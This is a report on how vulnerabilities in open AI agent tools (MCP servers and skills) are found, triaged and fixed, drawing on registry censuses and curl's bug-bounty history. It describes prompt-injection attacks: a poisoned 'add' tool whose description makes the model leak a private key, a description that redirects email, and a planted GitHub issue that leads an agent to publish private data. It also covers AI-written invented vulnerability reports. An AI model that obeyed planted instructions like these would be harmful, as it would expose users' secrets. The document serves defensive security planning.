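# Incentives for finding and fixing vulnerabilities in open AI agent tools

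## How agent tools are shared, and why their vulnerabilities go unfound

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions, such as reading files, querying a database or sending mail. The model only produces text, and agent tools, which are programs or instruction files, turn that text into operations on a computer or an online service. Anyone can write a tool and give it away, and public catalogues list tens of thousands of them. Many contain vulnerabilities, which are unintended weaknesses that attackers can exploit. An organisation that wants these found and fixed needs to know how the tools reach users and where repairs stall.

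The tools come mainly in two forms, MCP servers and skills. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that AI applications use to find and call outside tools. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published it in November 2024. In the MCP specification, the host is the AI application, such as a coding assistant; a server is a program that offers tools; and a client is the connector inside the host that exchanges messages with a server.

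### What happens when an agent uses a tool

A user who wants her assistant to send email might find an email server in a catalogue and copy a few lines into the assistant's configuration file. The lines contain either a command that starts the server on her machine or the web address of a server that someone else runs. The assistant then connects to the server and fetches its list of tools. Each tool has a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which formally specifies the inputs the tool accepts.

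When a user types a request, the host sends the model its standing instructions, the descriptions of every tool on every connected server, and the conversation so far. The model returns the name of a tool and the inputs for it. The host runs the tool and passes the result back to the model, which writes the answer. In *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, Li and Gao (2025) traced this process in four popular hosts and found that they ran whatever call the model returned with no independent check, except that Claude Desktop inconsistently blocked some calls.

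The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, but the protocol cannot enforce that. The hosts that Li and Gao studied ask for confirmation by default, but all of them offer a mode that runs tools without it.

A local server runs as an ordinary program under the user's own account, so it can read whatever the user can read. The Model Context Protocol security guidance recommends but does not require that hosts confine local servers to a sandbox, a restricted environment with few privileges. A remote server runs on its operator's machines. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) notes that the cloud platforms that server authors commonly use give each server a public address and require no login, so anyone on the internet can call its tools unless the author adds a login.

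Documentation has no effect on what ordinary software does, but an agent tool's description field is part of the text from which the model produces its next step. Li and Gao built a tool called "add" that adds two numbers. Its description contained an instruction to read the user's private login key first and pass the contents along in a spare input named "sidenote". A user who asked for the sum of 21 and 21 would hand over the key. In a second test, the attacker's tool never ran. Its description stated that the real recipient of any email was the attacker's address, and the model then entered that address into a different, legitimate email tool.

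Li and Gao ran each attack five times on each pairing of host and model. With Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the poisoned description got the host's own file-reading tools to run every time. With GPT-4o, it worked in 20% to 80% of runs, depending on the host. These 2025 tests show that the attacks are possible, but five runs per pairing can't establish how often they succeed today. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists large changes to how hosts and servers connect, including the removal of the opening handshake, but the attack route is still open because servers still write their own descriptions and can change them after installation.

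A skill is simpler than a server. It is a folder containing a file of instructions, SKILL.md, and sometimes other documents and scripts. The example in Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) teaches an agent to fill in PDF forms. When the agent starts, it loads only the skill's name and description. If a task seems to match, it loads the full instructions, then opens the linked files as needed and may run the bundled code. The agent does all this with the permissions the user has given it. Every skill contains instructions to the model, so a reviewer cannot identify a malicious skill just by looking for such text. Anthropic advises users to read every file in a skill from a less trusted source before using it.

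### Who publishes tools, and what a registry checks

Users find tools through registries, the public catalogues from which people or agents install them. Some registries store the files, including npm, the main public store of JavaScript packages, and Smithery, which specialises in MCP. Others, such as mcp.so and Pulse MCP, keep only an index. Li and Gao found that over 99% of the servers in the indexes they studied were in public repositories on GitHub, a code-hosting site.

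The Model Context Protocol project launched an official registry, in preview, in September 2025 (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Each entry holds a name, a description and a pointer to the package or online service, all supplied by the server's author. According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, authors must prove that they control the GitHub account or web domain in the server's name. The registry leaves security scanning to the package stores that host the code and to the marketplaces that copy its entries. Anyone can flag a server as spam, malicious or an impersonation, and the registry's maintainers can then remove it. A listing is therefore decent evidence of who published a server but almost none about whether its code is secure. The people who run the registry, package stores and marketplaces can also easily assume that someone else has checked the code.

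Skill directories work in a similar way. Vercel, a cloud-hosting company, runs one called skills.sh, which indexes every public skill that ships through its installer and ranks them by number of installs. Partner firms audit the skills, but according to Vercel's *About skills.sh*, the directory excludes only those that fail every partner's audit. Vercel's *Frequently Asked Questions* advises users who spot a problem to open an issue in the author's repository. This is a poor way to report a security flaw, because attackers can read public issues too.

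### Three problems with three remedies

Some vulnerabilities are honest mistakes. Anthropic's Filesystem server lets an agent work inside folders that the user has approved. According to the software company Red Hat, the server checked only whether a requested path began with the text of an approved one. Approving a folder named "allow_dir" therefore also gave the agent access to a neighbouring folder named "allow_dir_sensitive_credentials". The remedy is to correct the code and get users to upgrade.

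Some tools are malicious by design, or become so. The npm package postmark-mcp let agents send mail through the email service Postmark. By the count of Koi, the security company that exposed it in September 2025, fifteen versions worked as promised before version 1.0.16 added a single line that copied every outgoing email to the developer's own server. The security firm Snyk, which The Hacker News (2025) quoted, also judged that the author had built the backdoor to harvest mail. Asking such a maintainer for a patch is pointless. When Koi contacted this one he deleted the package, which hid the evidence and left every installed copy running. The remedy is removal, plus a warning to users to uninstall the tool and change any passwords that passed through it. (Koi put the damage at about 300 organisations, but that rests on a guess that a fifth of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use.)

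An agent can also read hostile instructions in ordinary content while every tool works as designed. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a demonstration with GitHub's official server, in which researchers posted an issue (a public bug report) containing instructions for the agent. When the user asked an assistant running Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues, the agent followed the planted text, collected details from the user's private repositories, including a salary, and published them in a proposed code change that anyone could read. Whoever builds and configures the agent has to prevent this, for example by limiting it to one repository per session, because GitHub could not have fixed it by patching its server.

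A real case can combine these types. Planted text may supply the input that triggers a coding mistake, and a poisoned tool description affects the model much as a planted bug report does. A security programme can usefully sort cases by who can remove the cause. For a coding mistake it is the maintainer (the person or team that looks after the project, often unpaid), for a malicious tool it is the registry, and for instructions in outside content it is mostly the maker of the host. A programme that rewards reports of planted instructions but sends them to server maintainers will pay for reports that lead to very few repairs.

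### The five stages of a repair

For a vulnerability in honest code, the path from discovery to safety has five stages:

1. Find: someone discovers the vulnerability and reports it.
2. Triage: someone decides whether the report is real, new, in scope and serious.
3. Fix: the maintainer, or a person who stands in for the maintainer, corrects the code.
4. Publish: an advisory, which is a public record of the vulnerability, tells users which versions to avoid.
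5. Deliver: the corrected version replaces the copies that people have already installed.

Security improves only when a vulnerability passes all five. The Filesystem flaw came close. The security company Cymulate reported it on 30 March 2025, and Anthropic acknowledged the report on 1 May and released a patch on 1 July. GitLab's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025), an advisory of the same date, names the affected versions, advises users to upgrade and thanks the finder, Elad Beber. The patch came 93 days after the report, at a well-funded company, and each user still had to upgrade to get it.

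Two other servers that Anthropic had published as reference examples fared worse. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) describes a flaw in the Postgres server that let an attacker slip database commands past a read-only restriction. Anthropic had retired the server in July 2025. A separately maintained copy, or fork, received a patch, but the retired package was still downloaded 21,000 times a week, a figure that includes automated downloads and so is not a count of users. Trend Micro found a similar flaw in the SQLite server after people had copied its code more than 5,000 times. Anthropic had archived that project, had labelled it unfit for production, and planned no patch. Each copy now has its own owner, so fixing one does not fix the others.

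The operator of a remote server can update it once for everybody. Updates to a local server depend largely on its configuration file. Li and Gao point out that if the launch command specifies the "latest" version, the machine fetches the newest release at every start. Users then get repairs without any effort, but they would also have received the malicious version of postmark-mcp. Specifying a fixed version blocks both, so the safety of automatic updates depends on how well each new release is checked.

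The weakest stage matters most, as a hypothetical example shows. If each of the five stages passes 80% of the vulnerabilities that reach it, about 33% (0.8^5) lead to safer users. If maintainers fix only 20%, the total drops to 8%. Finding every vulnerability would then raise it to just 10%, whereas returning the fix rate to 80% would restore the 33%. This calculation leaves out how the stages affect one another. For example, too many reports can overwhelm triage, and an advisory without a fix informs attackers as well as users.

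### Why so few vulnerabilities get that far

The author of a free tool usually earns nothing from it, and if it leaks someone else's files, that person bears the loss. Economists call this kind of harm to others an externality. Pride and reputation are still enough to motivate some authors to keep their tools secure. Padilla reported 68 vulnerabilities to MCP server authors in 2026. Some authors patched within a day, others stayed silent for weeks, and some had abandoned the code while the server stayed online. Most were individuals, and many had no security contact. These are one researcher's preliminary observations, made before many of the disclosure deadlines had passed.

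Incentives are only part of the explanation. Padilla argues that missing logins come from the protocol's design, which began with local servers and added remote ones later, so the standard set-up command creates a server that requires no login. A safer default would prevent that flaw in new servers without anyone having to find it.

Users cannot correct the problem by choosing better tools, because they cannot tell which tools are better. A catalogue may list two email servers, each with a description written by its own author and perhaps an install count. If one author spent a month on security and the other spent an afternoon, their listings look the same. The first author gains no users for the extra work and has less reason to do it again.

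Firms that depend on a tool could pay for its security, but a repaired tool is a public good that benefits all its users, whether or not they paid. Suppose fifty firms use one server, each expects to lose $2,000 a year to its flaws, and a review and repairs would cost $20,000. Together the firms would save $100,000 in the first year, but each would save at most $2,000, so none would pay for the work alone. This problem is less severe when one company has a large stake in the tool or its name on it, as GitHub does with its server, but it remains for the many small tools that no large company owns.

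Finding vulnerabilities takes skilled work that few maintainers can pay for. Security companies found most of the flaws described above, partly for the publicity. Koi and Invariant Labs both use their accounts of the flaws to promote their own products. This probably leads researchers to examine servers with well-known names, and the servers in these cases did carry the names of Anthropic, GitHub or Postmark. A researcher who examines an obscure server used by forty firms gets neither payment nor publicity, though an attacker may still find it worth an afternoon's work.

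A funder or registry has five main instruments for changing these incentives, and they act on different stages.

- A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for each valid vulnerability they report. It acts on finding, and it adds to the load on triage.
- An audit is a commissioned review of a defined body of code, which the buyer pays for whether or not the reviewers find anything. It also acts on finding, but the reviewers check their own results first and so leave less to triage.
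- Maintenance funding pays a maintainer, or someone who takes over an abandoned tool, for time spent on it. It acts mainly on fixing, and part of the money can go to triage.
- In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the maintainer first and publishes after a fix or a deadline, which Padilla set at 90 days. It acts on publishing, and the deadline gives the maintainer a reason to hurry the fix.
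- Registry rules are the conditions a catalogue sets for listing a tool, such as a working security contact or the withdrawal of versions with known flaws. They act mostly on delivery, because a registry can stop handing out a vulnerable version even when its author has disappeared.

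## Measure which tools are vulnerable and choose which to cover

Published estimates of the share of MCP servers with a security flaw range from about 1% to 97%. Researchers scanned different sets of servers and counted different things as flaws, and some never tested whether the flaws were real. A programme that plans from the wrong figure could hire far too many or too few reviewers.

### What a census of the registry found

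Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, downloaded the entire official MCP registry in August 2026. It held 72,606 version records for 21,643 servers. About four-fifths of the servers linked to a GitHub repository, but 2,548 of those links were dead. Kraishan obtained code for 14,353 servers, or 66% of the registry, and excluded the rest when calculating percentages. Nobody knows whether the excluded servers are more or less safe than the others.

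The scanner searched up to 40 files per repository for 31 text patterns in eight classes. One pattern matches a setting that turns off login. The scanner flagged a high-severity problem in 1,599 servers (11.1%). Most of these were flagged for unauthenticated exposure (1,373 servers, or 9.57% of the total), meaning that the code turns off login, accepts connections from any network address or lets any website call the server.

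The scanner found no tool poisoning, in which someone plants instructions to the model in a tool's description. Li and Gao found suspicious descriptions in 18 servers listed in other catalogues, and most of those were demonstrations. Both searches matched set phrases, so they could miss carefully worded instructions. Still, overt poisoning seems too rare for a programme to build its coverage around.

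### Correcting for the scanner's mistakes

A pattern match is only a lead. The share of a scanner's findings that turn out to be real is its precision, and Kraishan measured it by drawing 42 findings from each class that had any and judging them by hand. For unauthenticated exposure, 30 of the 42 were real, a precision of 0.71. Multiplying the observed share by the precision gives a corrected share:

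9.57% × 0.71 ≈ 6.8%

That is about 980 servers instead of 1,373. The estimate for command injection, in which an attacker's input runs as a system command, falls much more. Only 7 of the 42 flagged cases were real, so the estimated share of affected servers drops from 1.06% to 0.18%, or about 25 servers instead of 152. The corrected shares for the three high-severity classes with any findings add up to roughly 7.6%, compared with the 11.1% that the scanner flagged.

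| Class of finding | Severity | Servers flagged | Real, of 42 checked | Corrected share | Checks per real flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthenticated exposure | High | 1,373 | 30 | 6.83% | 1.4 |
| Unpinned dependency | Low | 425 | 39 | 2.75% | 1.1 |
| Unvalidated fetch | Medium | 191 | 30 | 0.95% | 1.4 |
| Token passthrough | High | 98 | 33 | 0.54% | 1.3 |
| Insecure secrets | Medium | 99 | 16 | 0.26% | 2.6 |
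| Over-broad permissions | Medium | 127 | 10 | 0.21% | 4.2 |
| Command injection | High | 152 | 7 | 0.18% | 6.0 |

An unpinned dependency is an outside component that the server installs without fixing its version. In an unvalidated fetch, the server downloads from any address it receives, which can include addresses on private networks. In token passthrough, the server forwards the caller's login credential to another service. Precision is high for flaws that can be identified from a single line of code, such as a missing version number, and low for those that depend on how the rest of the program uses a piece of text.

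The last column matters most for staffing. If each check took half an hour, for example, a reviewer would confirm an exposure flaw every 42 minutes but a command injection only every three hours. Checking the 152 servers flagged for command injection would take 76 hours, about 63 of them on false alarms. Three hours per confirmed flaw may still be worthwhile, since command injection can give an attacker control of the whole machine. But if outsiders forward unchecked scanner output for command injection, reviewers will reject five out of six reports.

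The 7.6% is probably too low. One person did all the labelling and counted undecidable cases as false. Kraishan also inspected 120 files in which the scanner had found nothing, and two of them contained a real flaw. Kraishan treats this 1.7% miss rate as small. Across the 248,817 files scanned, however, it would mean about 4,000 missed flaws, nearly as many as the 4,719 findings the scanner produced. Two cases are too few for a precise estimate (the 95% interval runs from 0.5% to 5.9%), but they show that a scan with no findings is weak evidence that a server has no flaws.

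Software can discard weak leads before a person sees them, though it also discards some real flaws. Zha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Smith in Action*, built a scanner called SCAN-MCP that uses language models to trace how data moves through a server's tools. They compared it with four alternatives on the same 100 servers and tried to reproduce each reported flaw on an isolated machine. Precision was 19% for Semgrep, a widely used pattern scanner, 51% for a language model reading the raw code, and 83% for SCAN-MCP. A Cisco scanner produced only two reports, both wrong. The team that built SCAN-MCP also judged the results, which may have biased them in its favor.

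With its filters on, SCAN-MCP produced 150 reports, of which 124 were real. With the filters off, it produced 519, of which 168 were real. Checking the 369 extra reports would have found 44 more real flaws, at about eight checks per flaw, compared with 1.2 for the filtered reports. Turning the filters off makes sense for a programme with idle reviewers, but not for one with a backlog.

Unfiltered scanner output is close to useless for choosing which tools to cover if nobody has checked a sample of it. In *Rethinking MCP Security*, Chen, An and colleagues (2026) assembled 64,611 distinct servers, and existing scanners labelled 96.89% of them risky, which is too many to help a programme decide where to start. Fewer than half of the sampled alerts were real, and the scanners disagreed with one another.

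### Why the published figures disagree

Estimates disagree partly because they use different denominators. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,899 servers, but its reported vulnerability rate of 7.2% is 42 of the 583 servers whose projects had at least ten stars (a star is a bookmark that GitHub users give to projects they like). Its 5.5% rate for tool poisoning is four of only 73 servers, because the scanner needed a working installation of each one. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 13%.

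Li and Gao collected 67,057 entries from six registries in mid-2025 but looked for vulnerabilities in only four of the registries. Their software could extract tools from only about 31,000 entries in those four, and they identified 833 of these (2.7%) as vulnerable servers. The rate ranged from 1.2% in the MCP Store index to 4.4% in mcp.so. Some entries point to the same code, so the 833 probably includes repeats.

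The results depend just as much on what the researchers counted. The similarity between the 7.2% from Hasan and colleagues and the 7.6% from Kraishan is a coincidence, so neither figure supports the other. Half of the servers that Hasan and colleagues flagged had passwords or keys left in the code, whereas most of the servers in Kraishan's estimate lack a login. Kraishan's corrected figure for badly handled secrets is only 0.26%.

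The same scanner can have very different measured precision in different studies. Li and Gao checked 41 servers that Semgrep had flagged and found a real flaw in 37 (90%), while Zha and colleagues measured Semgrep's precision at 19%. Li and Gao counted servers, and accepted a flaw if their reading of the code showed that a tool's input reached a dangerous operation unchecked. Zha and colleagues counted individual reports and accepted only those they could reproduce on a running copy. Precision therefore depends on the standard of proof as well as on the scanner, so a programme has to measure it against the standard its own reviewers will apply.

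Assumptions about the attacker can also raise the number of flaws a study finds. Zha and colleagues confirmed 124 flaws in 100 servers, far more than the other studies would suggest. They assumed the attacker can already call the server's tools, and they counted flaws that appear only when an attacker combines tools. In one example, a server blocks dangerous commands but has a tool that writes files, so an attacker can write a forbidden command into a file and then run the file. This is an emergency if the server is open to the internet. If the server runs on a laptop and only the owner's assistant can call it, the attacker first has to steer the assistant, for example through a malicious web page.

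Public advisories give the smallest counts. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists 24 validated vulnerabilities, 14 of them critical. In *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026), a search of CVE, the main public list of vulnerabilities, returned 116 entries, of which 35 concerned open-source MCP servers. Adding GitHub reports brought the total to 53 vulnerabilities in 45 servers. Kraishan's corrected rate implies that about 1,100 servers in one registry alone have a high-severity flaw. Advisories include only flaws that somebody has looked for and reported, so a programme limited to tools with past advisories will mostly revisit servers that have already had some attention.

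There are also fewer tools than the catalogues suggest. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, collected 16,950 server entries from six marketplaces. They rejected more than half as placeholders, unchanged copies or projects without working code, which left 8,060. These servers had 19,346 valid listings across the six sites, so adding up catalogue sizes counts each server more than twice on average.

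Guo and colleagues also report that 21.9% of the valid servers had been inactive for over a year. This can't be right as it stands, because they collected the data between July and September 2025, less than a year after Anthropic published MCP. Either the dates are wrong or many of these projects were not MCP servers, so a programme should not use the figure to estimate how many tools lack a maintainer.

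### What live tests add

Source code does not show how people have set up their servers, so Padilla tested running servers in four rounds in July 2026. Each round drew on up to 4,110 candidate addresses from eleven sources, including package stores and internet-wide scans. Padilla confirmed 640 distinct servers, ran the full tests on 414 and verified 68 reportable vulnerabilities by hand. If each vulnerability was in a different server, 16% of the tested servers had one. The other 226 servers refused the probes, answered in the wrong format or had gone offline, and they may differ from the ones tested.

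Padilla also reports that 91.8% of the tested servers lacked OAuth, a standard sign-in protocol, but a server without OAuth can still require a key or password. Padilla counts fully open servers for only one round, in which 106 of 464 (23%) let callers use tools with no credential. Judging by their names and descriptions, 687 tools across the 640 servers would run system commands for anyone who asked.

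Between 21 and 24 July, 193 of the 464 servers (41.6%) disappeared, which Padilla attributes mainly to test deployments, restarts and laptops going offline. Only 9 of the 41 servers that Padilla had rated critical disappeared (22%). The numbers are small, but an easy way to shorten the queue may be to probe each non-critical server again after three days and assign a reviewer only if it is still there. Critical servers should go to a reviewer without this delay. In Padilla's data, the second probe would have removed 43% of the non-critical servers from the queue.

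Live tests reach only servers on the internet, so they miss local servers, which Padilla thinks may be the majority. Source scans reach local servers but miss closed code and any setting that the operator changes at deployment. A registry snapshot covers every listing but contains no code. An estimate from one method therefore can't replace estimates from the others, and a programme that covers both local and remote servers needs code scans for the local ones and live probes for the remote ones.

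### Listings change after the review

A registry snapshot shows how often listings change, which the other methods miss. Of the 21,643 servers in Kraishan's census, 8,900 had published more than one version. Of these, 51.1% changed their description, their packages or the address they connect to, and 40.6% had at least one case of silent drift, a change in what a listed tool advertises or connects to while its name and identifiers stay the same.

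Many of these changes are harmless. The most common was a rewritten description, in 3,242 servers. More worrying, 370 servers (4.2%) kept the same name but moved their remote address to a different host. Kraishan thinks most of these were routine migrations, but neither the registry nor a user can tell a migration from a takeover. Li and Gao also found 516 listings that pointed to GitHub accounts whose names anyone could register again, so a stranger could put new code behind an old listing. A scan of the current code would not detect this risk.

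A review covers one version of a tool and no longer applies once the tool changes. Half of the servers that changed at all did so on the day of their first release. The registry does not record tool definitions (the names, descriptions and inputs that the model reads), so changes to those don't appear in these figures.

Silent drift is also a warning sign. Kraishan found that servers with silent drift had 2.96 times the odds of a high-severity finding, which would turn an 8% chance into about 20%. Drift probably does not cause the flaws. Kraishan suggests that both come from careless development, and servers that release often also have more chances to drift. A registry can still use drift as a signal because it can compute it for every listing without reading any code.

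### Why stars are a weak guide

Most catalogues show stars, which people may treat as a sign of quality. In Kraishan's statistical model, the odds of a high-severity finding fall by 22% (an odds ratio of 0.78) each time a server's star count multiplies by about 2.7, which is one unit on a logarithmic scale. A server with 1,000 stars is about 6.9 units above a server with none, so its odds are roughly a fifth as high (0.78^6.9).

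Servers with more stars have lower odds of a finding only when compared with servers of the same size and age. Popular servers tend to be larger, and each unit of log file count nearly doubles the odds (1.94). Having about thirteen times as many files cancels the advantage of 1,000 stars. Part of the size effect arises because more code gives the scanner more chances to match. Without these adjustments, the correlation between stars and findings is 0.008, which is indistinguishable from zero. The whole model, which also includes age, licence and recent activity, explains very little of where the flaws are (its pseudo-R², a measure of fit that runs from 0 to 1, is 0.05).

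Kraishan also divides the servers into ten groups by popularity. The share of servers with high-severity findings is lowest in the most popular tenth, at 7.5%, and highest in the second-lowest tenth, at 18.6%. That high rate probably reflects how the ranking broke ties, because almost exactly half of the servers have no stars, so the lowest groups must be equally unpopular. Kraishan suggests instead that the second-lowest group has enough visibility to attract users but not reviewers, which I doubt.

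The ten-star cutoff that Hasan and colleagues used would also exclude far more than half of the registry, because the median server in the census has one star. Popularity does matter for coverage, because a flaw in a widely used tool can hurt more people, but installs or active users measure that better than stars do.

### A rule for choosing coverage

Visible data barely predict which tools have flaws, so a programme should rank tools by the harm a flaw would do. That harm depends on how many people use the tool, what its permissions allow, and how easily an attacker can reach it. These factors multiply, because a tool that nobody can reach or that can do nothing sensitive is a small risk however many people install it.

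A simple score is enough. Take the estimated number of users. Multiply by 1 if the tool handles only public information, by 10 if it can read private data, and by 100 if it can run commands, move money or change records. Then multiply by 1 if only the owner's agent can call it, by 3 if it also brings in content from strangers, such as web pages or mail, and by 10 if anyone on the internet can call it without a login. Three made-up tools show the effect:

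| Tool | Users | Permissions | Exposure | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail assistant on users' own machines | 2,000 | 10 | 3 | 60,000 |
| Open remote server that runs commands | 50 | 100 | 10 | 50,000 |
| Weather lookup on users' own machines | 20,000 | 1 | 1 | 20,000 |

Ranking by installs alone would put the weather tool first and the command server last. The weights are judgements, and small changes to them would swap the top two tools, so a programme should cover both. User numbers are also rough. Package downloads include automated ones, and a remote server has no downloads to count, so its operator has to supply the figure.

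The programme should count unmaintained tools but handle them differently from maintained ones. Recent activity did not predict fewer findings in Kraishan's model, but it suggests that somebody could ship a repair. The best test is to write to the maintainer before spending money on the search. If someone answers, the tool can enter a bounty or an audit. If nobody does, paying people to find more flaws will mostly produce reports that no one acts on. A high-scoring tool with no responsive maintainer first needs a new one or removal from the catalogue.

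In practice the rule has five steps:

1. Merge the catalogues, remove duplicates and drop entries with no working code.
2. Score what remains by users, permissions and exposure.
3. Contact maintainers from the top of the list down, and separate the tools with a responsive maintainer from those without one.
4. Return a tool to the list when its code, its tool definitions or its remote address changes.
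5. Set aside part of the review time, perhaps a tenth, for tools drawn at random.

The random draw is meant to catch vulnerable tools that the score misses, and it also lets the programme estimate how common serious flaws are. If reviewers examine 100 random servers by hand and find a serious flaw in 8, the true rate is probably between 4% and 15%. The range is wide, but it applies to the programme's own catalogue and standard of proof. For skills, this kind of estimate may be the only one available, because all of the studies above measured MCP servers.

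## Check that reviewers can handle the reports

Each report takes time to review, so a programme should work out how many its reviewers can handle before it offers money for them.

### The capacity calculation

Suppose four volunteers each give 10 hours a month and an average report takes 3 hours. They can clear about 13 reports a month. If 20 arrive each month, the backlog grows by about 7 a month. After six months it holds 40 reports, or three months of work, so a new report would wait about 90 days before anyone opened it, which is the full deadline Padilla gave server authors.

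Reviewers may spend much of their time on reports that turn out to be wrong. If 5% are valid, they read 20 reports for each vulnerability they confirm, which takes 60 hours. At that rate, the four volunteers would confirm one every six weeks. If an hour of skilled review is worth $75, each confirmed vulnerability costs $4,500 in review time, nine times a $500 bounty. Raising the valid share to 15% would cut review time to 20 hours, or $1,500. That would save $3,000 per confirmed vulnerability, compared with $500 from abolishing the bounty.

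Reviewers need more hours than the average month requires, because reports arrive in bunches. If arrivals and review times are random, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average time from arrival to answer, in months, as 1/(μ − λ), where μ is the number of reports the team can clear in a month and λ is the number that arrive. With μ at 13.3, the average wait is 9 days if 10 reports arrive, 23 days if 12 arrive, and three months if 13 arrive. The formula treats the team as a single reviewer, so the exact figures will be off, but waits do rise steeply as a team nears its limit. This team should plan for about 10 reports a month.

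Valid reports also take more work than invalid ones, because somebody has to write a patch and an advisory. If that takes another 5 hours and the same four people do it, 40 hours will cover only five valid reports a month, even if no invalid ones arrive. Many agent tools have a single maintainer, who will reach this limit sooner unless a funder pays for help.

Review time also varies widely around the 3-hour average. A reviewer might confirm a missing login in half an hour but need half a day for a subtle injection flaw. A month with 26 missing logins at half an hour each and 9 other reports at 3 hours each would fill the same 40 hours, so a forecast by type of flaw is more useful than a single total.

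### When a higher bounty makes security worse

A higher bounty attracts more valid reports, but it can attract invalid ones faster. Suppose the same team raises its reward and sees this change:

| Per month | Lower bounty | Higher bounty |
|---|---|---|
| Reports that arrive | 10 | 30 |
| Valid reports among them | 4 | 6 |
| Reports the team reviews | 10 | 13.3 |
| Valid reports the team confirms | 4 | 2.7 |
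| Valid reports left waiting | 0 | 3.3 |

Finders now send 50% more valid reports, yet the team confirms a third fewer. When a team receives more reports than it can review, the number it confirms is the number it can review times the share that are valid. This team can review 13.3 reports a month and confirmed 4 a month before the bounty rose, so the higher bounty helps only if more than 30% of the reports it now receives are valid (4 ÷ 13.3). Finders also know about several more unpatched flaws each month, and some will eventually publish them.

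The result depends on reviewers being unable to tell valid reports from invalid ones quickly. If they could dismiss each invalid report in ten minutes, the 24 invalid reports would take 4 hours and the 6 valid ones 18, and the higher bounty would be worthwhile. Language models have made quick dismissal much harder, because they write invalid reports that look as careful as valid ones.

AI tools have made findings cheap to produce. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) quotes an example from Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, reviewing them would cost $128,000.

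### How the reports overwhelmed curl

curl is a free program and code library that moves data across the internet, and its maintainers put the number of installations at perhaps thirty billion. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, writes about its security reports almost weekly, so the history is unusually well documented.

The project opened a bounty in April 2019 on HackerOne, which takes in vulnerability reports for other organisations. By the time it closed on 31 January 2026, the project had confirmed 87 vulnerabilities through it, and finders had received over $100,000, or somewhat more than $1,150 per vulnerability. For most of those years, more than 15% of reports were valid. By about the end of 2023, the project had received 415 reports, of which 64 were vulnerabilities, 77 were mostly ordinary bugs and 274 were neither.

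The bad reports had been easy to spot until language models began writing them. In December 2023, the team received a neat description of a memory error in curl's WebSocket code, with a proposed fix. The lead maintainer read the code three times without finding the error, asked the reporter where it was, got a series of invented answers and closed the report that afternoon. The project later announced that it would ask every reporter about AI use and ban anyone who sent AI-written rubbish, in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog in May 2025.

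The bans did not restore the share of valid reports, which fell below 5% in 2025. According to *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025), three or four reports arrived each week that September. Assessing one took from hours to several days and usually involved several of the team's seven members. If each took 10 hours of combined time, the team would have spent about 150 hours a month confirming less than one vulnerability on average.

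The project ended all payment and moved its reports to GitHub's private reporting feature at the start of February 2026. GitHub sent the full text of each secret report by ordinary email and gave the team no way to publish rejected reports, label them or exchange notes that the reporter couldn't see. On 1 March the project went back to HackerOne, still without offering money.

More reports then arrived, and they were mostly accurate. One came every 20 hours on average, according to Stenberg's weekly letter, *Daniel's week*, of 18 April 2026, more than twice the rate of the previous September. daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of one of his posts, puts the valid share that month at 15% to 16%. By late May the rate was four to five times that of 2024, and in *The pressure* Stenberg (2026) describes spending almost all his days on the queue.

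The team then refused all vulnerability reports throughout July. One person emailed a report anyway, and Stenberg ignored it. The maintainers rested and returned to work on features, but many reports still came in after the break. In September Stenberg cleared the inbox and wrote thirteen advisories, but he had half a dozen new reports to assess by the end of the week, according to his *Daniel's week* of 13 September 2026.

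The worst stretch came in October, when about 10 new reports arrived per day over one weekend and the days after it, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of 24 October 2026. The team also had thirteen confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for publication. At 3 hours a report, 10 reports a day would require 210 hours of review a week, or more than five full-time reviewers. Stenberg (2026) reports in *ignore the slop* that invented vulnerabilities had practically vanished since spring. The project had received hundreds of reports in a few months, all with some AI involvement, and most were correct but far too long.

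From 26 October, curl asked finders to file anything below high severity as a public GitHub issue, so that outsiders could help assess it. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) concedes that this doesn't reduce the work per report and gives attackers slightly more time. He accepts that risk because the maintainers were at the limit of what they could manage, and because over 90% of submissions in recent years were below high severity.

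A correct report still takes time, because someone must decide whether the fault is a vulnerability or just a bug. In November, at the project's request, Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 suspected vulnerabilities. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the team judged 5 of them to be vulnerabilities and 36 to be ordinary bugs. Three of the other four were not bugs, and the fourth recommended a change that would have created the flaw it warned about. Ordinary bugs made up 80% of this batch, compared with about 43% of all reports earlier in the year.

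### Google's pause and the growth in CVEs

Google also froze a bug bounty, despite having far more staff than curl. Its Open Source Software Vulnerability Reward Program had paid since 2022 for flaws in the open-source code that Google releases, such as the programming language Go. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* that the programme has accepted no new product vulnerabilities since 1 October 2026. Google blamed a steep rise in automated submissions, most of them invalid.

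Earlier reports still count, and Google may take some through its separate bounty for cloud products. It also points finders to a scheme that pays for security improvements to its open-source projects, and it has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027. Google had warned in March about a surge of AI-written reports describing invented or trivial bugs (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*).

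The Internet Bug Bounty, the pooled fund behind curl's rewards, stopped taking submissions on 27 March, according to *curl ai slop summer of bliss*, a post on the blog of the software vendor Pinggy. An agent-tool programme that hopes to rely on another organisation's bounty and reviewers may find that neither is still available.

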